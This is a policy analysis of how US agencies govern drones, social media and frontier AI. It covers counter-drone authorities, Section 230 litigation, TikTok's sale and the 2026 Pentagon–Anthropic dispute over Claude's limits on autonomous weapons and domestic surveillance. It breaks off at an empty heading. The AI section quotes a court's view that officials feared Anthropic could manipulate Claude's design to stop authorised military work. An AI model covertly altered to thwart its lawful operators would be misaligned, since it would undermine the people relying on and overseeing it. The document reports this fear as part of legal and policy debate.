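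In a joint advisory for police forces and stadium owners, the FAA, DOJ, FCC and DHS (2020) went through the methods one by one (DOJ is the Department of Justice):

| Method | How it works | Law it might break |
|---|---|---|
| Radar or camera | Senses the drone itself | Few surveillance problems, but radar needs a radio licence |
| Radio listening | Reads signals between drone and pilot | Wiretap law |
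| Jamming | Drowns out those signals or GPS | Bans on radio and satellite interference |
| Hacking | Takes over the drone's controls | Computer-crime and aircraft piracy laws |
| Net, bullet or laser | Stops the drone physically | Aircraft sabotage law |

The advisory used "may" throughout because a device's legality depended on how it worked. It also left open what police could do in an emergency. But a lawyer would still have discouraged a police chief from buying a jammer.

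### Exemptions, one agency at a time

Congress dealt with the problem by exempting particular agencies from these laws. It first exempted the Pentagon and the Energy Department, in the defence act of December 2016, so that they could protect certain military and nuclear sites. Donohue (2025) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the military's powers were tied to particular locations.

On 5 October 2018, DHS and the Justice Department also gained the power to track, take over or destroy a drone that posed a credible threat to a "covered facility or asset", a category that included federal prisons, people under Secret Service protection and major public events. They could also help at another mass gathering if the state's governor asked. Under the law the departments "may" act, so they had permission but no duty to protect any particular crowd.

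The 2018 powers were due to expire after four years. The U.S. Code's *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft* lists eight extensions between September 2023 and March 2025 alone, one of them for five weeks. In December 2024, after a wave of reported drone sightings in New Jersey, supporters of a bill to empower state and local police tried to pass it in the Senate. Another senator blocked it, according to the Congressional Record (2024), and the Senate passed one more extension instead.

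The powers of DHS and the Justice Department to bring down drones lapsed on 30 September 2025, when the government shut down. Bloomberg Government's *Shutdown Blocks Extension of Drone Fighting Authority* (2025) reported a bipartisan bill in late October to restore them for three years. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairman Garbarino Issues Statement on Vote to Reopen Government, Extend DHS Authorities* (2025) describes their return, which came only with the law that reopened the government on 12 November. For six weeks, the two departments had no clear legal right to bring down a drone over a crowd, although nobody had decided to take that right away.

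Even with the powers in force, the federal government had too few teams. *Playbook or Rental?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that venues had asked the FBI and DHS for help 121,000 times since 2018 and received it 77 times. The National Football League counted about a dozen drone incursions at its stadiums in the 2017 season and 2,845 in 2023.

The SAFER SKIES Act, part of the defence act for fiscal 2026, became law on 18 December 2025. It extended the federal powers to September 2031, widened them to cover law enforcement and public protection, and let state and local police and prison officers stop drones until the end of 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) sets out the conditions. The Justice Department and DHS completed them with a rule on 1 July 2026. Officers who only detect drones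 and warn pilots take an online course. Those who disable drones must attend a two-week FBI course in Alabama, or a shorter one if they work only in prisons. They may use only approved technology, and their department must have a signed plan for each operation. An agency that knowingly acts without the required federal coordination risks a fine of up to $100,000 or suspension of its powers.

By the day the rule came out, the FBI had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies.

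### A drone over a full stadium

Suppose a quadcopter appears above 70,000 people at a league football game. The FAA bans flights near large stadiums during these games, so the pilot has already broken a federal rule. The table shows who may respond.

| Action | From 2018 to December 2025 | Under the 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Spot it by eye, camera or radar | Anyone, with a licence for the radar | The same |
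| Track it by reading its signals | An FBI or DHS team, if one was covering the game | Also police with the online certificate |
| Jam it or take control of it | The same federal team | Also police with the two-week certificate and approved equipment |
| Net it or shoot it down | The same federal team | The same officers, if force is necessary |

Before the act, local police at most games could do little except look for the pilot. Now a certified officer who judges a threat credible can respond, but the response must be proportionate. A hobbyist filming the match might not justify taking the drone down. The act gave stadium guards no new powers. The police department must notify the FAA within five minutes of activating equipment that can disable a drone, and report any use of it within 48 hours.

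Shooting down a drone over a crowd can be unwise even when it is legal, because debris would fall on people. A jammed drone could also come down on them. CSIS describes two better tools, a net that tows the drone away and a system that takes over its control link and lands it in a chosen spot. Officials at the 2026 World Cup expected to have about 90 seconds to decide what to do after detecting a drone.

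The Secret Service used a jammer in such a setting even before the new act. *Secret Service Jammed Drone During Army-Navy Game in Baltimore* (2026) reports that the agency brought down a drone at a football game President Trump attended. A game without the President would probably have had no team with a jammer.

### The World Cup

The World Cup began in June 2026, three weeks before the new police rule took effect, so the government swore in about 60 trained state and local officers as temporary federal officers. The FBI was in charge in three of the 11 American host cities and DHS in the other eight. The host states received $250 million for equipment, and the FAA closed the airspace around stadiums, fan festivals and team hotels.

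The FBI detected almost 1,600 drones around the stadiums and seized more than 700, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026). The Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026) credits the operation with catching the drones before they could disrupt the tournament. DroneDJ (2026) reported in early July that officials had stopped more than 300 drones without force but would not say how.

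These results show that the agencies could find and confiscate hobbyists' drones in large numbers, but they provide much less evidence about attacks. The totals leave out any drones the sensors missed, and CSIS judged during the tournament that few of the seized drones belonged to malicious pilots. The Drone Girl's *700+ drones seized at World Cup* (2026) also reports that high-risk flights were a small share of the total. The most serious case that summer was an alleged plot by five men to fly explosives over a martial arts event at the White House. The FBI disrupted it before the event, without having to bring down a drone.

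### Control through the product

The US government also tried to control which drones Americans could buy, mainly because officials feared that Chinese drones could send pictures of sensitive places to China, or that China could disable the drones or cut off spare parts in a crisis. DJI denies that it shares users' data with the Chinese government, and American officials have published little evidence that it does.

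Congress barred the Pentagon from buying Chinese drones in 2019 and most other federal agencies in 2023. From December 2025, the second ban also covered most purchases made with federal grants, which affected police and fire departments. The bans protected government users but put little pressure on DJI, because it sold mostly to consumers and businesses.

The FCC had a stronger tool, because nearly every drone contains a radio and new radio equipment generally needs FCC approval before it can be sold. Congress had ordered the FCC to block new DJI products if no security agency reviewed them within a year. On 22 December 2025, the day before the deadline, the FCC went further and added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to its list of security risks. New models on the list cannot get approval, though the FCC soon made temporary exceptions for some, including drones the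 Pentagon had vetted. By July 2026 the FCC was considering a draft on components from listed companies, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

Supporters hope the decision will give American manufacturers a market and reduce dependence on a rival state. Farmers, surveyors and fire departments object that American drones often cost several times as much. The decision does little to prevent attacks in the near term, because people can keep flying the drones they own and shops can keep selling models the FCC has already approved. An attacker can also build a drone from parts.

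### Whether divided authority is a safeguard

The division of powers is partly deliberate. The counter-drone law states that it gives the security departments none of the FAA's authority, and gives the FAA none of theirs. An officer guarding a stadium will focus first on the drone, so the FAA has to consider the risk to nearby airliners. *Testimony of Steven Willoughby* (2025) told senators that DHS had carried out nearly 1,500 counter-drone deployments since 2019 with no significant effect on air traffic. Willoughby runs the programme and had a reason to present it well, but the record gives some support to making the departments coordinate with the FAA.

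Two mistakes in Texas in February 2026 showed what happens when agencies do not coordinate. Border officers near El Paso fired a laser on loan from the Pentagon at what turned out to be party balloons. The FAA abruptly closed the city's airspace, initially for ten days, but reopened it within hours, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. About two weeks later, soldiers shot down a border agency drone because the agency had not told them about the flight.

 

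The agencies then tested such a laser on an old Boeing 767 fuselage and agreed on safety rules in April, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026). The FAA's separate power over airspace let it protect air traffic in the first case, but it would have been better if the agencies had agreed on rules before anyone fired.

Whether police may jam drones' radio signals is still in dispute. The SAFER SKIES Act exempts police from the sabotage, piracy, wiretap and computer-crime laws, but it does not mention the Communications Act's ban on jamming. In July 2026 FCC staff gave police 180 days' permission to use approved jammers, reasoning that officers in the federal programme share the government's immunity. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) reports that CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group,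 argues the FCC cannot create an exemption Congress left out. CTIA also wants protection for lawful signals near a jammer, which at a stadium could include fans' emergency calls.

The case on privacy is more mixed. Police who read a drone's signals may learn who is flying it and what it is filming, and some pilots are journalists or people recording a protest. The law normally lets police keep intercepted signals for no more than 180 days, and the July rule forbids using the powers solely to interfere with free speech. But the Justice Department and DHS audit the police, and both use the same powers. The FAA is not always a neutral check either. In 2014 it closed the airspace over protests in Ferguson, Missouri, and recordings later showed that local police had wanted to keep news helicopters away.

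Involving more than one agency benefits air safety and privacy, but those benefits do not justify the six-week lapse or the shortage of trained teams. Congress could have renewed the powers on time and paid for more training while keeping the FAA's role intact.

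## Social media: harms that no agency was given

The FAA could regulate consumer drones because the law already counted them as aircraft. No agency had a statute that fitted social media as closely. Private companies built Facebook, YouTube and TikTok with private investors' money and still run them, and most of the revenue comes from advertisers. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, took in $201 billion in 2025. Federal agencies spend roughly $1 billion to $2 billion a year on all advertising, so they would be a minor customer even if they spent it all with Meta.

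Social media became a national security concern after a Russian company, the Internet Research Agency, posed as American activists online during the 2016 presidential election. Facebook estimated that the Russian company's posts may have reached 126 million people. Parents and doctors were more worried about teenagers' mental health. An agency that wanted to deal with either problem faced legal obstacles from a 1996 law and the First Amendment.

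### What Section 230 shields

In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it screened its message boards. Another court had cleared CompuServe, a rival that did not screen. Services therefore had an incentive to leave everything up. Congress removed that incentive with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The section, codified in the U.S. Code as *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, says that no one may treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. It also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

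| Complaint | Does Section 230 protect the platform? |
|---|---|
| A user's post defames a neighbour | Yes, but the neighbour can sue the user |
| The platform deletes a user's post as offensive | Usually |
| The platform lies about its own privacy practices | No, because these are its own words |
| A user uploads a pirated film | No, copyright law applies |
| The platform commits a federal crime | No |
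| Autoplay keeps a teenager watching all night | Courts disagree |

Congress added an exception to Section 230 for sex trafficking in 2018. The disagreement over design features grew after a 2021 case about Snapchat's filter that displayed a user's speed. Parents of young men who died in a crash at more than 100 miles an hour said the filter encouraged reckless driving. A federal appeals court let the case proceed because the parents were objecting to Snapchat's own product. Such claims have had mixed results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230*.

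Repealing Section 230 would expose platforms to more lawsuits, but it would not let an agency order them to delete false posts. The First Amendment protects most false statements, along with much hateful or upsetting speech. Brannon and Holmes (2024), in *Section 230*, expect the First Amendment to block some lawsuits over platforms' decisions to host or remove posts, though probably fewer than Section 230 does. The Supreme Court also indicated in 2024 that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected speech. An order to demote false health claims could therefore bring lawsuits from users and platforms.

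### Five agencies with part of the job

Several federal bodies had some responsibility for social media:

| Body | What it covers | What it can do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Deception, unfair practices and children's data | Sue companies and enforce orders against them | Lawful posts |
| Federal Election Commission | Paid political advertising and foreign election spending | Require disclosure and seek fines | Most unpaid posts |
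| FBI | Crimes and covert foreign influence | Investigate, and warn platforms | Cannot order a platform to remove lawful posts |
| Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | Security of election systems | Advise officials and companies | No regulatory power over platforms |
| Surgeon General | Public health | Issue warnings | No power over products |

The FTC had the strongest powers. In 2012 Facebook settled charges of deceiving users about privacy and accepted an order barring further deception. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica later obtained data on up to 87 million users through a personality quiz. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, only about 9% of its 2018 revenue, for violating the order. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so the penalty depended on the 2012 order.

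The election regulator's powers were poorly suited to the Russian operation. The Internet Research Agency spent about $100,000 on Facebook advertisements, but most of its audience saw ordinary posts, which needed no disclaimer.

Surgeon General Vivek Murthy warned in 2023 that social media could pose a serious risk to young people. The next year he asked for warning labels like those on cigarettes, but only Congress could require them.

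Congress has filled a few gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* describes a 2025 law, enforced by the FTC, that requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent. The Senate has also passed a bill on children's and teenagers' data, but no law makes one agency responsible for social media's effects as a whole.

### Homeland Security's work on false information

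DHS took on false information through its work on elections. In January 2017 it classed election systems as critical infrastructure, and the next year Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within the department. During the 2020 election, CISA forwarded local officials' reports of false posts, such as ones giving the wrong voting date, to the platforms, which decided what to do with them. It also ran a website that corrected rumours about voting. By the 2022 election, CISA had stopped forwarding reports.

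In April 2022 the Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board to coordinate its work on false information. The board had no power over platforms, and officials said part of its purpose was to protect free speech. But they explained this poorly, and opponents compared the board to the "Ministry of Truth" in George Orwell's *1984*. The department suspended the board after three weeks and abolished it in August.

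Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued federal officials for pressing platforms to remove posts about covid-19 and elections. In July 2023 a judge barred many officials from urging companies to take down lawful speech. In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the restrictions by six votes to three in *Murthy v. Missouri*.

The majority held that the plaintiffs had no standing, meaning they had not shown the kind of injury that would let them sue. If a health official asks Facebook to remove a post when Facebook is already removing similar posts under its own rules, the user cannot easily prove that the official caused the removal, or that it will happen again. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought one plaintiff had shown both and that officials had coerced Facebook. The majority did not decide when persuasion becomes coercion.

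Agencies could therefore keep talking to platforms, but the next administration did not want them to. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump signed an order against federal involvement in censorship. The following month the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and CISA placed on leave staff who had worked on election misinformation. Congress had never given either agency a specific duty to counter false information on social media, so the administration could end most of this work without a new law.

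### TikTok and the question of ownership

Security agencies had more influence over TikTok because a Chinese company, ByteDance, owned it. Officials feared that China could obtain data on about 170 million American users or secretly change which videos they saw. They published little evidence that China had done either in the United States. An interagency committee that reviews foreign investment began examining ByteDance in 2019. Courts blocked Trump's first attempt to ban the app in 2020.

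In April 2024 Congress gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok's American business. After that, app stores and hosting companies that kept serving the app could owe up to $5,000 for each user. The maximum penalty for 170 million users would be $850 billion, so the law put pressure on firms such as Apple and Google as well as on TikTok.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline. The Court relied on the government's interest in protecting Americans' data, so it did not have to decide whether fear of manipulated videos would have justified the law. TikTok shut down in the United States for several hours, but Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement while officials negotiated a deal.

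A new American joint venture took over TikTok in the United States in January 2026. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each got 15%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the law would still treat the venture as foreign-controlled. The venture is responsible for American users' data and for retraining the recommendation algorithm, which it licenses from ByteDance. Critics doubt that this arrangement complies with the law's ban on cooperating with ByteDance over the algorithm, but the law lets the President decide whether a sale qualifies.

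Congress could act because it defined the danger by who owned the app, without judging any particular video. The law does nothing about autoplay or late-night notifications, which American companies also use.

### Why courts and states filled the gap

State attorneys general could sue social media companies without a new federal agency because they already enforced laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. Lawyers for injured users could bring negligence claims. Both groups focused on product design and on what companies had concealed, which helped them avoid Section 230.

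| Case | Main claim | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, one user | Meta and YouTube designed their services negligently | Jury verdict of $6 million, now on appeal |
| New Mexico, child safety | Meta harmed children and hid what it knew | $375 million in penalties and $567 million more from the judge; Meta said it would appeal |
| Multistate case in Oakland | Meta hid addictive design and collected young children's data | Settlement of up to $17.1 billion |
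| New Mexico, privacy | Facebook misled users about their data | $25 billion judgment; Meta said it would appeal |

The Los Angeles plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman, known in court as KGM, who said she became addicted as a child. In March the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Meta argued afterwards that she was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The judge refused to order a new trial. The appeal matters far more than the money because thousands of similar cases are waiting.

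In New Mexico, the judge ordered safeguards as well as payments. The safeguards include warnings, hidden "like" counts and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that he left autoplay and infinite scroll alone because Meta's competitors use them too. A regulator could have written one rule for all the companies. The judge could not make Meta collect personal data from children under 13 to check their age, because a federal privacy law forbids it.

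The largest child-safety case began with a 2023 lawsuit by a group of states. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in August 2026, and Meta settled with 47 states about a week later. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) lists the changes Meta agreed to make, including a hard cap on children's daily use, no push notifications during school hours and stronger age checks. Meta earns $17.1 billion in revenue about every 31 days, so the design changes may matter more than the payment.

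The October judgment was for privacy violations, not harm to teenagers' health. It arose from the Cambridge Analytica affair, over which 48 other states had settled, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026). If the judgment is upheld on appeal, New Mexico, with about 2 million people, will collect five times what the FTC obtained for the whole country in 2019. Meta's chief lawyer called the case an attempt to tax speech.

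Higher courts may still undo much of this. MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026) reported that Meta has asked the Supreme Court to review a similar case from Nevada. For now, plaintiffs have an advantage because the federal appeals court for the western states ruled in August 2026 that a company that loses an early argument over Section 230 cannot appeal immediately. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) warns that services of every size will have to pay for long lawsuits even when the law protects them.

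States have also passed their own rules. In 2023 Utah became the first to require parental consent for minors' accounts, and others followed with age checks or time limits. A federal judge struck down Arkansas's law in March 2025. That August the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its law while a challenge continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the law was probably unconstitutional. In September an appeals court upheld most of California's limits on personalised feeds for children but blocked its rule on "like" counts. Meta has now agreed to limit these counts in its settlement with states, including California, which the court had stopped from requiring this by law.

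### Does social media harm teenagers?

In surveys by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the share of American high-school girls who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt attributes much of the rise to smartphones and social media. The timing fits his explanation, but the pandemic had also disrupted teenagers' lives by 2021, and trends in other countries have varied.

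The best causal evidence for harm comes from Facebook's early history. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, so the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could compare students who had access with those who did not yet have it. They found that Facebook worsened students' mental health by about a fifth as much as losing a job does. This design rules out the explanation that unhappy students used Facebook more. But the students were older than the children in the lawsuits, and Facebook did not yet have an infinite stream of recommended videos.

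On the other side, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski in 2019 analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. They found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge object that this analysis combines social media with television and boys with girls. They find correlations of up to about 0.2 between girls' social media use and well-being, or 4% of the variation. Even these larger correlations do not show whether social media use affects well-being or well-being affects use.

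In experiments, researchers ask people to give up social media for a while. A 2024 review of these experiments by the psychologist Christopher Ferguson found an average effect close to zero, but Haidt replied that some of the breaks were so short that people might still have been missing their apps. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded in 2023 that existing research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

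An average effect close to zero could still hide serious harm to a minority of teenagers, along with benefits to others. A small effect can also harm many people when the population is large. If social media raised the rate of depression among 10 million girls by two percentage points, 200,000 more of them would be depressed.

This uncertainty makes it hard for Congress to say what an agency should prevent, and hard for states to defend their rules in court. A jury's task is easier because it only has to decide whether a company harmed one person or misled the public. The companies also owned much of the evidence. Internal Facebook research linking Instagram to some girls' poor body image became public in 2021 through a leak to the *Wall Street Journal*, since no agency regularly inspected such studies.

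### The free-speech case against a single owner

An agency responsible for harmful information would have to decide what is false or dangerous, and would sometimes be wrong. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the covid-19 virus was man-made. It stopped in May, as scientists and officials took the possibility of a laboratory origin more seriously. A government ban might have been harder to reverse, and would have applied to every platform.

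The agency would also pass to the next President. Democrats who in 2022 wanted Homeland Security to counter false claims about elections might not have wanted the same office to do so in 2025. The Trump administration had condemned federal pressure on platforms, but in October 2025 it announced that Facebook had removed a group page about immigration agents in Chicago after the Justice Department contacted the company. Officials said people were using the page to target agents, while critics saw an attempt to silence people monitoring the government.

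These objections are weaker against an agency that would handle only data collection, deceptive claims and researchers' access to company records. *Social Media* (Cho and Zhu, 2025) lists federal oversight among Congress's options. Regulating recommendation systems would be harder, because changing how they rank posts also changes which speech people see. The New Mexico judge declined to order changes to Meta's algorithms partly for this reason, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026), a local report that cites CNBC.

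## Frontier AI: why firms built it and how little the state buys

Frontier AI companies, like social media companies, sell mostly to private customers. But the Pentagon also wants their products for work such as intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. In 2026 it tried to make one of them, Anthropic, drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. The Pentagon bought too little to force the change as a customer, so it turned to its legal powers.

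### From public laboratories to company data centres

Governments funded AI research for decades before it produced much that companies could sell. From 1963 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, funded AI work at MIT, and soon after at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. The Air Force and the National Science Foundation paid for early work at the University of Massachusetts on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Canadian grants supported Geoffrey Hinton's research on neural networks at the University of Toronto.

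A university could still lead the field in 2012, when Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest with a network trained on two video-game graphics cards. Google bought their small company the next year. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. By 2026 companies and their investors funded, built and ran the leading American models, and most of the buyers were private too.

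The cost of computing did the most to push universities and agencies out of the lead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said training GPT-4, the company's 2023 model, cost more than $100 million. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending commitments at nearly $900 billion, almost five times what the federal government spent on all research and development in 2024. Anthropic will spend that money over several years, but no federal science programme is close to that amount. El Capitan, the Energy Department's supercomputer for nuclear weapons work, cost about $600 million.

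Congress could have found more money, but it would have had to commit it before anyone knew how well the technology would work. Investors were willing to take that risk. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and gained an estimated 100 million users in two months, companies raising money for the next model could also point to a mass market, which a government laboratory would not have been selling to.

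Pay and data also favoured companies. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years, while most federal civil servants cannot earn more than about $197,000 a year. Companies trained their models on much of the public web and sometimes on pirated books. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over the pirated copies, a legal risk that a federal agency would have found hard to take. The government holds huge amounts of data, but privacy and secrecy laws restrict its use, and a chatbot would learn less about the world from tax records than from the web.

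There is no public sign that the government has a secret AI programme at the same level as the companies, though there is a precedent in cryptography, where the NSA was ahead of academics in the early 1970s. Such a programme would need a great deal of electricity and enormous numbers of advanced chips, which come mostly from Nvidia. Anthropic was the first company to put a frontier model on the government's classified networks, and when the Pentagon considered removing it, an official complained to reporters about how hard that would be. Removing it would have been easier for an agency with an equally good model of its own.

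### The state's share of the money

Public spending on AI is small beside private spending, even when the public figures include work that has little to do with frontier models:

| Spending or revenue | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | 2025 | About $410 billion |
| The same four companies' forecasts | 2026 | About $650 billion |
| OpenAI's revenue | 2025 | About $13 billion |
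| Anthropic's revenue | First nine months of 2025 | About $2.5 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue | First nine months of 2026 | About $33 billion |
| White House request for civilian AI research | Fiscal 2025 | About $3.3 billion |
| Pentagon request for AI | Fiscal 2025 | $1.8 billion |
| Pentagon request for autonomous systems, including drones | Fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion |
| Pentagon awards to four AI companies | July 2025 | Up to $800 million in total |

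The capital spending covers warehouses and ordinary cloud computing as well as AI, and the 2026 figure combines forecasts from February, but the gap is still very large. The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. The four companies expected to spend that much about every 20 days in 2026.

Anthropic's 2026 revenue total combines $16.3 billion for the first half (Franzen, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, 2026) with $16.95 billion for the third quarter (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026). Despite this revenue, the company had an operating loss in the third quarter (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

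The Pentagon's 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI allow it to spend up to $200 million on each company but don't commit it to spending that much. Anthropic took in $200 million about every 26 hours in the third quarter of 2026.

Court filings from the dispute allow an estimate of the government's share of Anthropic's business. In March 2026 Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector sales, valued existing and expected Pentagon contracts at more than $150 million a year. He expected more than $500 million a year from all public-sector customers, according to Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation*. Anthropic's total revenue was running at $14 billion a year in February, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

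| Seller | Government buyer | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of integrated circuits, 1962 | All federal agencies | 100% |
| SpaceX, 2025 | All federal agencies | 20.9% |
| Anthropic, at February 2026 revenue | All public-sector customers | 3.6% |
| Anthropic, at February 2026 revenue | Pentagon | 1.1% |
| Anthropic, at third-quarter 2026 revenue | Pentagon, had the contracts survived | 0.2% |

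These shares leave out defence contractors that use Claude in their own work, so the military's share including this indirect use was higher. But Ramasamy also included sales the company had not yet made. Correcting for either problem would still leave the Pentagon a minor customer. Sacra, an investment research site, reports that no customer provided more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

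### Two limits on military use

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024, through partnerships between Anthropic and other defence contractors. Anthropic set looser terms for military users than for civilians. Military users could, for example, use Claude to analyse lawfully collected foreign intelligence, but not for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight or for mass surveillance of Americans.

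In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic were negotiating over a version of Claude for GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI service. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its usage policy with permission for "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract within 180 days. Anthropic accepted most of the change but kept its two limits.

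Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5:01 p.m. on the 27th to agree. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Hegseth threatened either to force the company to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act or to exclude it from military supply chains as a security risk. The company points out that these threats contradict each other, because one implies that Claude is essential and the other that it is dangerous. Amodei refused on 26 February.

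Anthropic justified its limit on autonomous killing by saying that it had never tested Claude for this use and did not think the model reliable enough. On surveillance, it argued that Congress wrote the existing laws before software could combine and analyse so much information about so many people, so a lawful programme could still be dangerous. The company also argued that it could not interfere in military operations once the Pentagon had the model, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

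Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in either banned use but objected to letting a company decide. Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and a commander cannot stop mid-operation to ask whether a supplier's policy covers it. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argued in its statement *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor that can withhold or change a critical technology creates an operational risk even if the vendor means no harm.

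Both positions have some merit. An arms maker does not normally choose its customer's targets, and voters can remove a President but not a chief executive. But a supplier may know better than its customer what a product cannot safely do. The Pentagon had also accepted the same two limits before.

### The "supply chain risk" designation

On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial activity with Anthropic. He also told Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, ended its agreement with the company the same day.

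The formal decisions came on 3 March under two laws. A military procurement law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier when an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader because it covers the risk that "any person" might do so. To Anthropic's knowledge, no American company had received such a designation before. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff on 6 March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

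The designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation applied only when they used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts. An aircraft manufacturer could not use Claude to write software for a fighter jet but could still use it to write software for an airliner.

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because challenges under each law go to a different court. Parloff, a legal journalist, followed the California case, in which Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction in March. Lin ruled for Anthropic in late August. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation unlawful retaliation for the company's speech.

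The case under the 2018 law went to the federal appeals court in Washington, where three judges declined in April to pause the exclusion while the case continued. They weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, two judges stressed how unpredictable AI models are. The third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the decision "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

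The court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that officials "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from doing work they considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On this reading, a supplier can be a risk without being hostile.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, because it had overturned three major rulings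 that favoured the executive since 2018. Unless that happens, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law despite Anthropic's win in California.

### What the other labs did

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of Hegseth's post. The company accepted use for lawful purposes but said the contract and its technical safeguards would prevent domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Critics doubted that wording based on existing law would restrain the Pentagon much. Altman later admitted the timing had looked opportunistic, and OpenAI negotiated stronger language on surveillance. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, and Google reached a classified agreement in the spring.

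The labs' employees did not all agree with their managers. Anthropic's appeal brief (2026) lists OpenAI staff among the supporters of the company's request to pause the designation. If the companies had shared a position, the Pentagon might have had to choose between accepting the limits and having no frontier model. Because several suppliers were willing to sign, the Pentagon could credibly threaten to leave Anthropic, which NASA could not have done with SpaceX.

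### How a minor customer can still threaten a firm

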